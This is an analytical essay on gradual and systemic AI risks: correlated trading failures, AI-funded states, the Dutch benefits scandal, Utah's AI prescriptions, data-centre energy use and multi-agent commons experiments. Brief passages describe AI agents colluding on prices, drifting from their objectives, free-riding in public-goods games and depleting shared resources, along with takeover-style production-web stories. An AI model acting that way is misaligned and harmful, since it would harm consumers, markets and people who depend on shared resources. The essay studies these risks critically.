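With 250 trading days a year, independent firms would overwhelm the market about once in 38,000 years. With one shared model, all 100 would sell together on 12 or 13 days a year. Dividing the firms among five models would prevent most of the total failures but make moderate ones common, because a single faulty model would make 20 firms sell at once.

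Firms may still have good reasons to share a model. If the shared model errs on 1 per cent of days, each firm that adopts it makes a fifth as many mistakes. But the market as a whole goes from almost never failing to failing two or three times a year. Part of the harm from those failures is an externality, which no firm can avoid by choosing its own model carefully.

In practice, firms' errors are partly correlated. If the correlation between any two firms' errors is *ρ*, averaging across *n* firms gives as much protection as averaging across *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, 100 firms give about as much protection as three independent ones. Adding more firms hardly helps, since even a million would give less protection than four independent ones.

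Buying models from different suppliers may not make their errors much less correlated. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if each had picked at random among three wrong answers. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, which firms are most likely to trust with important decisions. Some wrong answers also tempt people, so part of the overlap may come from the questions rather than from shared training. Models that agree on test questions may also disagree about when to sell shares.

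Correlated failure is also hard to notice beforehand. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call it "monoculture collapse" and warn that a group of safe AI agents is not necessarily safe. Their report covers agents inside a single organisation, where a manager can choose different models or add a human check. In an open market, nobody has that authority over all the firms, and a regulator may not know which models they use.

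### How central banks see the danger

Official concern grew quickly between 2025 and 2026. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026, Hall was warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee's own assessment that month examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information.

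In June 2026, the Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, warned that AI agents could make a crisis worse "especially if their objectives drift from original goals", according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn what makes agents herd. It is also considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit trading across a whole market. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reported that Breeden doubts firms can keep a person in charge of every action an agent takes.

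The market that worries the Bank, in which AI agents devise and execute trading strategies on a large scale, does not yet seem to exist in Britain. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 86 per cent of 196 financial firms used AI, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people still made and carried out. Breeden said in June that investors mainly used AI for lower-risk work such as research.

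US officials have similar worries. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reported that 87 per cent of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its November 2026 stability report named AI as a salient risk, though many meant cyberattacks or a fall in AI companies' share prices. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said that AI agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up bank runs and overwhelm the usual safeguards.

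### From a bad day to a lasting catastrophe

The losses from Barr's bank run, unlike those from the flash crash, can outlast the panic. Suppose a fund owns shares worth $100 million and has borrowed $90 million to buy them. If prices fall by 8 per cent and recover 20 minutes later, the fund is no worse off. But if its lender demands repayment during the fall, the fund must sell the shares for $92 million, and after repaying the loan it has only $2 million left of its own $10 million. The later recovery benefits whoever bought the shares. If banks lose money this way and depositors start to withdraw, the banks may stop lending to sound businesses, which then cut jobs.

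A crash would become a catastrophe only if it lasted long enough to force sales, hit institutions with large debts, and spread faster than central banks could lend to those institutions. No flash crash has done this so far, though Min and Borch cite estimates that about 14 small ones occurred on an average trading day in the US. In 2012 dormant code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes and ruined it, but a competitor bought the firm and the market carried on. The financial crisis of 2008 did cause lasting damage, but Perrow himself denied that it was a normal accident and blamed wrongdoing by financiers.

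This record is reassuring about the markets of the past 15 years. In each case, investors outside the loop still had money and their own view of what the shares were worth. The 2010 recovery depended on them because the fast traders could hold only a few thousand contracts. If those investors came to rely on the same models as everyone else, they might refuse to buy or might sell too, and a five-second pause would give them no reason to change their minds. Nobody has shown that this would happen in a real market. The Bank's simulations are an early attempt to find out.

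Overcharging could last much longer than a crash because nothing visibly breaks. A few extra cents on a litre of petrol is not a catastrophe, and high margins tend to attract new competitors. The harm would be far greater if overcharging affected food, rent and energy at once, particularly in something like Critch's production web, where a newcomer would have to compete with a largely closed group of automated firms. No study has found collusion on that scale. Competition authorities might struggle to stop it even if they found it, because US and European law mainly forbids agreements between firms, and the petrol stations may never have made one.

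## Governments that depend less on their citizens

Competition law protects customers only if a government is willing to enforce it and to update it when markets change. Voters and courts push governments to act for the public. Governments also have reason to do so because they need people to pay taxes, work as officials, serve as soldiers and obey most laws voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues think that this need may do more than elections to keep states aligned with their citizens, and that AI could remove it.

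### What states need people for

The historical argument draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that rulers became more responsive to their subjects because they relied on them for money and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues add that states needed skilled workers and motivated armies, so they had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. They think such investment helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. But a state that needs people may also try to make them obedient. Agustina Paglayan argues in *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), which they cite, that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach respect for authority.

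AI would weaken this dependence first through taxation. In the earlier example of a simple economy, AI raised output from 100 to 150 while wages fell from 60 to 30. If the government taxes all income at 30 per cent, its revenue rises from 30 to 45, but the part that comes from wages falls from 18 to 9. If it then neglected schools and hospitals so badly that wages fell by a tenth, it would lose only 2 per cent of its revenue, compared with 6 per cent before AI. The government would depend for its revenue mainly on the owners of the machines.

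A government that mistreats its soldiers and police, or the communities they come from, also risks having them overthrow it or stand aside while others do. In August 1991, elite KGB troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Autonomous weapons might not refuse such an order. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help governments predict unrest and stop it early, which would weaken the threat of revolt. Intent alignment alone does not solve this problem, since an obedient weapon would have attacked the parliament if the coup leaders had ordered it to.

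People who apply the law can use judgement. A clerk can overlook a missing signature, and a judge can find that a penalty doesn't fit the offence. Software that applies rules uniformly could reduce bribery and favouritism, but it could also remove mercy. In the longer run, AI systems might draft and interpret laws so complex that citizens could not follow them without AI help. Politicians would still vote, but they would rely on AI to tell them what to propose, how to word it and what the existing law means.

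### What oil states show

Some governments are already funded largely by outside income, such as oil revenue, instead of taxes on their people. Political scientists call countries with such governments rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as a partial preview of government funded by AI. People who pay no tax have less reason to take part in politics, and rulers can spend the oil money on keeping elites and the army loyal.

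The evidence on whether relying on oil makes countries less democratic is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, in the Middle East and elsewhere. But oil exporters differ from other countries in many other ways, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800. It found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries more authoritarian, and in some tests was associated with more democracy.

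Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They accepted that oil might have done no harm before the 1970s, but found that it had clearly hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took much of the profit until governments in developing countries gained control of it in the 1970s. Thad Dunning's *Crude Democracy* (2008) argues that oil can even stabilise democracy in very unequal countries, because the rich have less to fear from elections if the government can spend oil money instead of taxing them.

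These studies make it likely that oil revenue helps dictatorships survive once they control it. The evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker, and Norway, which was democratic long before it found oil, has remained so. If AI works the same way, its political effect will depend on who receives the income and what institutions exist when the money arrives. But the comparison may understate the danger, because oil states still need human police, soldiers and officials, whereas AI could let a government do without them, and no country has yet been in that position.

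### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Even a state that depends on its citizens can turn against some of them. From 2005, Dutch parents could claim part of their childcare costs from the state, up to 96 per cent for those on low incomes. The tax authority paid in advance and checked the details later. Parents had to pay a share of the costs themselves and prove that they had.

The tax authority's rule on repayments ruined families. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, describes an "all or nothing" approach in which parents who could not document part of a year's costs had to repay the whole year's allowance, even if they had acted in good faith. Some families had received about €30,000 a year and had to repay several years. In DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’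 after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, objected to making someone repay €10,000 because they could not justify €10, and said the law did not require it.

The authority also used software to choose whom to investigate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk classification model, adopted in 2013, that learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a risk score based on several dozen factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. For the highest-scoring ones, payments stopped as soon as the model selected them, and the officials who examined them could not see why they had been selected.

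People made many of the worst decisions. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. A special anti-fraud team assumed that 80 per cent of the people it investigated were "bad". In its best-known case, which affected 232 families, investigators eventually found no fraud. If the authority had labelled parents fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it also automatically accused them of intent or gross negligence and refused to let them repay in instalments. Between 2012 and 2019, officials put that label on 25,000 to 35,000 people. The Venice Commission cites a finding that 94 per cent of the labels were unjustified.

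Political pressure made this worse after the public learned in 2013 that a criminal gang had been bringing people to the Netherlands to claim housing and healthcare subsidies. Politicians demanded action, and the tax authority then had to show that its new methods recovered enough money to pay for themselves. The amount recovered was a proxy objective for stopping fraud, and officials could increase it by taking money from innocent parents.

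By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Some had lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages had broken up. People with low incomes or immigrant backgrounds suffered most. Poorer families often owed more because they had received more.

Amnesty International calls the risk model a "small but important" part of the scandal, which seems right. The model was discriminatory, did not show why it flagged people, and directed officials towards people they already distrusted. But even a fair and accurate model would have flagged parents with small errors in their paperwork, and the authority would still have made them repay everything. If the repayment rule had been proportionate, the same biased model would still have subjected foreigners to unfair checks and delays, but far fewer of them would have gone bankrupt.

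Correction took years because the state failed at all three steps of the control loop described by Chin and colleagues: sensing, deciding and intervening. Case managers warned about the policy, but senior managers ignored the warnings or never received them. Ministers apparently did not know the scale of the problem. Parents could complain only through a central call centre, and the authority would not tell them what they had done wrong.

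Officials who did know did not change the policy. In 2009 the state's own lawyer advised the authority to assess each family individually, but the authority adopted the stricter rule. In 2017 its chief legal adviser described serious problems in an internal memo, which parliament did not receive in full until December 2020. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the highest administrative court overruled those decisions until October 2019.

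The court changed its position after lawyers, journalists, the national ombudsman and individual members of parliament pursued the matter. The government resigned in January 2021. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) concluded that the rule of law did eventually work, though a decade after the lawyer's advice. The wider argument about profiling continues, and in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

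Throughout the scandal, the Dutch state needed taxes, workers and public cooperation as much as any rich democracy does. This dependence gave it little reason to protect a fairly small group of mostly poor parents. Minorities therefore need the protection of courts and a free press even when the economy needs their work.

### Handing over prescriptions in stages

Dutch officials at least looked at the cases the software selected. The US state of Utah is testing how far it can reduce human review. In January 2026 it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew doctors' prescriptions. A physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, but in a later phase physicians would check renewals only afterwards (KUER, *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) says the AI must pass complex cases to a physician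 and patients can always ask for one.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which oversees the state's doctors, learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. In April its 11 members called on the state to "immediately suspend" the renewals (Axios, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026). The state refused, but it removed two drugs from the list.

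In October, Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for eight acne medicines that patients apply to the skin. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how oversight loosens:

| Patients | Physician's check |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, in a weekly review afterwards |
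| All later patients | At least 10 per cent, once a month |

The early stages could easily miss rare mistakes. Even if physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. Nolla also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to its medical adviser in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, but those patients were not using the service. Suppose that in the final stage the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets five wrong. A 10 per cent sample has a 59 per cent chance of missing all five. Over a year, sampling would almost certainly catch at least one error, but nobody would have checked about nine in ten of the bad prescriptions that patients received.

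For acne creams, this may be a sensible trade-off. The usual side effects are redness and peeling, and the app costs about $5 a month, while a dermatologist typically charges $150 to $300 a visit. Utah's AI office also points to long waits and a shortage of medical workers. The greater concern is that each successful stage makes the next seem normal, even when the drugs are riskier. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". No person writes Nolla's prescriptions, but each one still carries a clinician's name, so a human is responsible on paper for a decision that no human made.

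The doctors' protest had an effect. Nolla met the licensing board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Two other companies with new pilots need regulators' written approval before they can reduce human oversight. The Nolla pilot lasts a year and could be extended for two more, so Utah can still decide to end it. That decision would be harder if many patients had come to rely on the service and the state had fewer doctors to replace it.

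### How damage spreads between economy, state and culture

People usually count on one part of society to correct another. Governments can regulate companies that behave badly, and the public can turn against a government that does. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can spread damage, because people can use influence over one system to gain influence over another, whatever their purpose. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. AI companies already have reasons to resist rules that would reduce their profits. If automation makes them richer and workers poorer, they will have more to spend on lobbying, and their opponents will have less.

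Public payments to people who have lost their wages would prevent a great deal of hardship and may be necessary, but the government could reduce or withhold them. This can leave people vulnerable, as it did the Dutch parents, many of whom lost both their payments and their savings when officials misjudged them. Kulveit and colleagues call relying on the state in this way "shifting the burden", because people no longer need the economy to serve them but need the state to do so even more.

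Culture is part of the same loop. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, and those that severely harmed their communities tended to die out with those communities. AI systems can now also create and pass on ideas. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Conversations with it spread online and entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now easily imitate it. The harm was small, but the case shows how an idea can spread partly because machines reproduce it well. More persuasive systems could promote political movements that people would otherwise abandon. A government could restrict these systems, but that would give it more power over what citizens hear about it.

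Whether these connections lead to disaster depends on how strong they are. If people lost half a point of influence in politics for every point they lost in the economy, and vice versa, an initial loss of 10 points in the economy would grow and level off at about 13. If they lost 1.1 points instead of half a point, each loss would be larger than the one before, until people had no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think such connections exist, but they don't estimate their strength. Tobacco is a mixed precedent, because the industry delayed regulation for decades but many governments eventually restricted smoking.

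### Whether people would notice and stop it

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what would counteract the harm. The paper criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh, who distinguished decisive from accumulative risk. It argues that the feedback loops in their scenarios only make matters worse, and that the scenarios treat people as onlookers while technology changes society.

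In Jedlička's account, people act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. AI now threatens the jobs of many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

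Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong labour protections, China's Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States regulates AI more lightly. The same technology could therefore cause a backlash in one country and deepen dependence in another. That weakens the claim that disempowerment would be global, although competition could still spread it if the most automated countries became the most powerful.

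Jedlička's term "social singularity" describes a point at which reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives, so predicting disempowerment might help prevent it.

The objection is strongest against accounts in which society drifts towards ruin without a serious fight. It is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss checks and balances and propose several ways to intervene. They argue that people may notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because companies that profit from automation can use the profits to oppose limits on it, and governments may fear falling behind their rivals. The Dutch parents noticed immediately that something was wrong but could not make the state stop.

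Past revolts are less reassuring than their number suggests. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the technology they attacked. Later workers gained more through unions and the vote because they could stop production by striking and their governments needed them as soldiers. AI threatens both sources of leverage. Jedlička also concedes that crushing a revolt can strengthen those in power, and that a society could drift for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. By then, a government with automated police might no longer need to compromise.

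However, the Dutch parents won because lawyers, journalists and politicians took up their case and a court reversed its position, not because they threatened to strike or revolt. Although they won late and after great harm, their case suggests that institutions can protect people with little economic power, so a fall in the value of human work need not end democracy.

Kulveit and colleagues need to show that such institutions would weaken as people's economic value fell, and that each loss of influence would cause further losses faster than people could reverse them. Jedlička needs to show that people would resist while firms still needed workers and governments still needed soldiers, and that their resistance would produce lasting rules. Utah's doctors won a say in the second pilot within six months of their protest, but the state still needed doctors to review the prescriptions.

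## Resource depletion and environmental damage

The Dutch parents could see who was harming them, but environmental damage often falls on people who live far from its source or have not yet been born, so complaints may come too late or never. AI could add to this damage in three ways. Data centres use energy, water, land and materials. AI could speed up an economy that already exceeds environmental limits. And in the last stage of Critch's production web, machines use up or destroy things that people need but machines don't.

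### What data centres use

The best figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks the world's energy supply. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In its newest forecast, from November 2026, the agency expects this to roughly double to 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The world totals in the table come from two other IEA reports, covered in Down To Earth's *Global power demand to grow 3.6% in 2026 as renewables overtake coal* and *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

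| | 2025 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 485 TWh | 1,000 TWh |
| Whole world | 28,600 TWh | 33,600 TWh |
| Data centres' share | 1.7% | 3.0% |

Data centres use much of this electricity for work unrelated to AI, such as storing files, streaming films and running company websites. The IEA expects electricity use to triple at AI-focused centres by 2030 and to grow by 40 per cent at conventional ones (Kauf, 2026, *Key questions on energy and AI*). Combined with the agency's April forecast of 950 TWh in 2030, those rates imply that AI-focused centres used about 170 TWh in 2025, or 0.6 per cent of the world's electricity. Their share would rise to about 1.5 per cent by 2030.

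These shares are small but growing quickly. Data centres' electricity use rose by 17 per cent in 2025, while total electricity use rose by 3 per cent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data centres account for only about a tenth of the growth in electricity demand to 2030. Industrial motors, air conditioning and electric vehicles each account for more, as NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA* reported.

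Data centres' effect on the climate depends on how their electricity is generated. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that the IEA expects their carbon emissions to rise by 70 per cent by 2030. By then coal will supply about half the electricity for China's AI data centres, and natural gas about 60 per cent for those in the US. In the European Union, renewables will supply nearly 70 per cent of data centres' electricity. The IEA's April report projected emissions of about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or roughly 2 per cent of emissions from the world's power stations.

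Local effects can be much larger than the global average. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply at their peak, though developers won't build all of them. In the US, 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. A grid with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more customers, so new demand does not always raise electricity bills. Where the grid is already full, regulators decide whether the data centre or other local customers pay for the new lines and power stations it needs.

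The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimates that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water used to generate their electricity and make their chips. The world withdraws about 7,000 times as much from rivers, lakes and wells, but a data centre can still strain the supply of a dry town. Mining for chips and batteries causes damage elsewhere, as does discarded equipment, often in poorer countries whose people get little of the profit.

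### Why efficiency may not reduce the total

The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by a factor of ten or more each year, faster than efficiency has improved in any other energy technology. Data centres still use more electricity every year. This may be partly due to the rebound effect, in which people use more of a resource as using it becomes more efficient and cheaper.

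Suppose people ask an AI system to do 1,000 tasks a day and each takes 2 watt-hours, for a total of 2,000 watt-hours. A better chip then halves the energy per task to 1 watt-hour. If people still asked for 1,000 tasks, total use would fall by half. But the tasks are now cheaper, so people ask for 3,000, and total use rises to 3,000 watt-hours, 50% more than before. If demand had risen to only 1,500 tasks, the rebound would have cancelled half of the saving, and total use would still have fallen by a quarter.

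Energy savings from more efficient AI can also be lost when people start using it for more demanding tasks. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now. But generating videos or having AI agents carry out long tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a text query. If 100 text queries used 100 units of energy last year and use 10 units this year, a single agent task that takes 1,000 times as much energy as one of this year's queries would add 100 units, more than the 90 saved.

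Efficiency does not explain all of this growth. The major AI providers reported that their active users tripled in a year, and many of the new users probably came because the models improved. The IEA's figures are consistent with a rebound effect but do not measure how much of the growth it caused. In the short run, shortages of chips, transformers and grid connections limit total electricity use more than demand does. While these shortages last, a more efficient chip may save no electricity, because operators can fit more work into the same building.

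### Phones and the memory-chip shortage

Data centres and phones use the same basic kinds of memory chip, and in 2026 there were not enough for both. Multiyear contracts and AI orders now take up about half of memory makers' capacity, according to the market research firm IDC (Mediasat, *IDC*, 2026). In the second quarter, the average prices of the two main kinds of memory rose by 47 and 63 per cent. Phone makers shipped 22 per cent fewer phones in the third quarter than a year earlier, a record fall that IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) attributes to memory costs.

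IDC expects the average price of a phone to rise from about $455 in 2025 to $586 in 2026 and $682 in 2027. Buyers of cheap phones lose most, since makers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025 but may ship only about 180 million in 2027. Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) reports that IDC expects shipments in 2027 to fall by 20 per cent in the Middle East and Africa but by only 3 per cent in the United States. New factories are due to open in 2028, but IDC expects them to supply AI and servers first because these are more profitable.

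Memory makers sold to AI companies because they paid more than consumers, and the customers who could pay least went without. Nobody had to break a rule or disobey an instruction. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose access to land and energy in the same way.

The memory shortage is weak evidence of catastrophe. Phones are less essential than food, and people can keep an old one for another year. Companies can also build more memory factories, whereas nobody can create much more farmland. The companies buying the memory are run by people and sell services to other people. The size of the shortage is also uncertain. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a larger fall for 2026 than the 14 per cent IDC now expects. For 2027, IDC expects a fall of 12.6 per cent, while another research firm, Counterpoint,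 expects 6 per cent. Average prices also overstate the increases buyers face, because the average rises when cheap phones disappear, even if no maker raises a price.

### The case against growth as a goal

AI might do more environmental damage through what it helps people produce than through its own use of resources. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that AI cannot be aligned with human values unless the economy that produces it is too. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth. Its supporters argue mainly that economic activity is closely tied to energy and material use, that extra income adds little to well-being once people's needs are met, and that growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway.

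The environmental argument starts from planetary boundaries, which are scientists' estimates of how far people can disturb nine natural processes, including the climate, the supply of fresh water and the flow of nutrients through soil and sea, before they risk serious and perhaps irreversible damage. People have already crossed seven of the nine. Crossing a boundary makes damage more likely but does not mean that collapse is near. Billions of people still lack essentials, even though the world economy already uses too much.

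Some forecasters expect AI to make the economy grow explosively. O'Neill and colleagues think the extra production would outweigh any gains in efficiency, partly because the owners of a more efficient factory usually produce more with it (the rebound effect). They also warn that developers in a growth-oriented economy would in effect be training AI to pursue endless growth, and that a superintelligent system might then treat people as resources for its own expansion.

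That last step is weak. Developers train models to answer questions and finish tasks, not to raise GDP, and AI systems don't automatically adopt the goals of the economy that produces them. A more modest claim is enough for the argument and easier to defend. If companies don't pay for the environmental harm they cause, AI that makes them more productive will usually help them cause more of it, even if every system does what its owner asks.

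O'Neill and colleagues propose replacing maximising with satisficing, which here means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any one aim to an extreme. The standards come from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut". Its inner ring marks the minimum people need of things such as health, education and energy, and its outer ring marks the planetary boundaries. A good economy stays between the two.

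The earlier example of goods and clean water shows why this might help. With 10 units of resources to divide, a system told to secure at least 4 units of each would stop somewhere between 4 and 6 units of goods, instead of using up nearly all the water. Welfare would then be between 3.18 and the maximum of 3.22, so the community would lose almost no welfare by choosing the safer goal.

But the designers have to know which minimums to set, and anything they leave out gets no protection. Minimums can also conflict. If the community needed 6 units of each, it could not have both, and satisficing would not determine which to give up. O'Neill and colleagues would leave the question of what is "enough" to democratic deliberation. They apply the Doughnut to an imagined future in which AI improves health and education and reduces pressure on land, but worsens employment, climate change and water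 use. Even a well-informed assembly would find that future hard to judge, because some people would gain and others would lose.

They also favour caps on energy and material use, which would stop a rebound by fixing the total.

### The case that growth can become cleaner

AI could save more energy than it uses. The IEA estimates that well-documented applications, such as controlling industrial processes more precisely, could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3 per cent of the world's final consumption. That is more than three times the 1,000 TWh (3.6 exajoules) that data centres are likely to use in 2030. *Green and intelligent* (Stern et al., 2025) gives a more optimistic estimate, that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in just three areas: electricity, meat and dairy, and cars. The lower figure is about nine times the emissions that the IEA projects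 for data centres that year.

These are estimates of what people could do, and the IEA's estimate applies only if they overcome barriers such as a lack of skills and data. O'Neill and colleagues fairly object that over 80 per cent of studies describe AI's environmental effects as positive, but most look at one application at a time and ignore AI's effects on the economy as a whole.

The IEA estimates that faster growth from AI would raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, which could roughly cancel the 3 per cent saving. The increase would be small because the growth would mostly occur in rich countries and in office-based services, which need less energy than heavy industry. The agency concludes that energy policy and technology matter much more than any boost from AI.

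There is also good evidence that economies can grow while doing less harm to the climate. According to the British government, Britain's domestic emissions halved between 1990 and 2022 while its economy grew by 79 per cent. Those figures overstate the progress because they exclude emissions from making imported goods, but emissions still fell a lot when imports are counted. Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) reports that the IEA expects worldwide electricity demand to grow by 3.6 per cent a year for the rest of the decade while emissions stay roughly flat.

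O'Neill and colleagues say that politics, not a lack of technology, holds back action on climate change. They are partly right. US coal use rose in 2025, partly because the government pushed to delay closing coal plants so that they could supply data centres. But better technology has clearly helped. Renewables are due to generate more of the world's electricity than coal in 2026, largely because solar panels became cheap.

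The faster the economy grows, the faster the harm from each unit of output must fall just to keep total harm from rising. The table shows the required rates.

| Yearly growth in output | Output after 20 years | Yearly fall in harm per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.8 times as large | 2.9% |
| 10% | 6.7 times as large | 9.1% |
| 18% | 27 times as large | 15.3% |

If electricity use grows by 3.6 per cent a year and emissions stay flat, emissions per unit of electricity fall by about 3.5 per cent a year. That is fast enough to offset ordinary growth, but far too slow for the 18 per cent growth in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, unless most of the new output needs hardly any energy. Keeping harm constant would also leave the seven boundaries crossed.

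The IEA and O'Neill and colleagues are therefore partly discussing different futures. The IEA models AI that makes office work more productive, and its reassurance is convincing for the next decade if that is mainly what AI does. Its model is much less informative about an economy in which robots build factories and more robots. O'Neill and colleagues have the better argument about that future, although nobody knows whether it will happen.

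### Whether AI agents can share a resource

If AI agents come to manage fishing fleets, farms and factories, it will matter whether they can avoid using up shared resources. *Cooperate or Collapse*, a 2024 paper by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, tested this with a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same language model, shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution for up to 12 simulated months. In the fishery, each agent decided how much to catch every month, and the group then discussed the results. The remaining fish doubled before the next month, up to the lake's maximum of 100 tonnes.

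Five agents share a lake that starts with 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double. The group could take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 10 tonnes per agent. If each agent takes 12 tonnes instead, 40 tonnes are left and grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20 tonnes, which grow to 40, and the agents catch all of those in the third month.

Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested destroyed the resource. Even with the best model, groups lasted the full year in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did better when they could talk to each other, and also when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The second result suggests that many failures came from not thinking ahead.

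Curvo and colleagues repeated the main experiments in 2025 and added newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. They found that large models could sustain the resource without that prompt, while small ones still needed it. In mixed groups, the stronger models sometimes led weaker ones to cooperate. Models have improved a great deal since then, and more capable ones should easily work out how many fish to leave.

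More capable AI agents may not be more willing to limit their use of shared resources. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a game in which each could contribute to a common fund or keep its money and still benefit from the fund. Some ordinary models cooperated consistently, but models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, often contributed little. An agent that thinks carefully about its own payoff can see that it will end up with more money if it leaves the contributing to others. The game tests willingness to share costs rather than to conserve a resource, and o1 is now an old model, so the result is a reason to test current systems rather than evidence of how they behave.

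Managing shared resources would be harder in some ways in the real world than in the simulation. Five agents around one lake can see the damage quickly and discuss it, whereas millions of firms share the atmosphere, and most of them have told their managers to maximise profit. But real fisheries have quotas and inspectors, and AI could make both cheaper.

### When machines need different things from people

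*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells production web stories in which people eventually lose resources including arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen. The stories don't explain the physical process, but rough arithmetic shows how growth alone might cause these losses.

People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If that grew by 18 per cent a year, it would reach roughly 1,200 terawatts after 25 years, equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. If the energy came from nuclear power, that heat would warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air so far, even though the power stations emitted no carbon.

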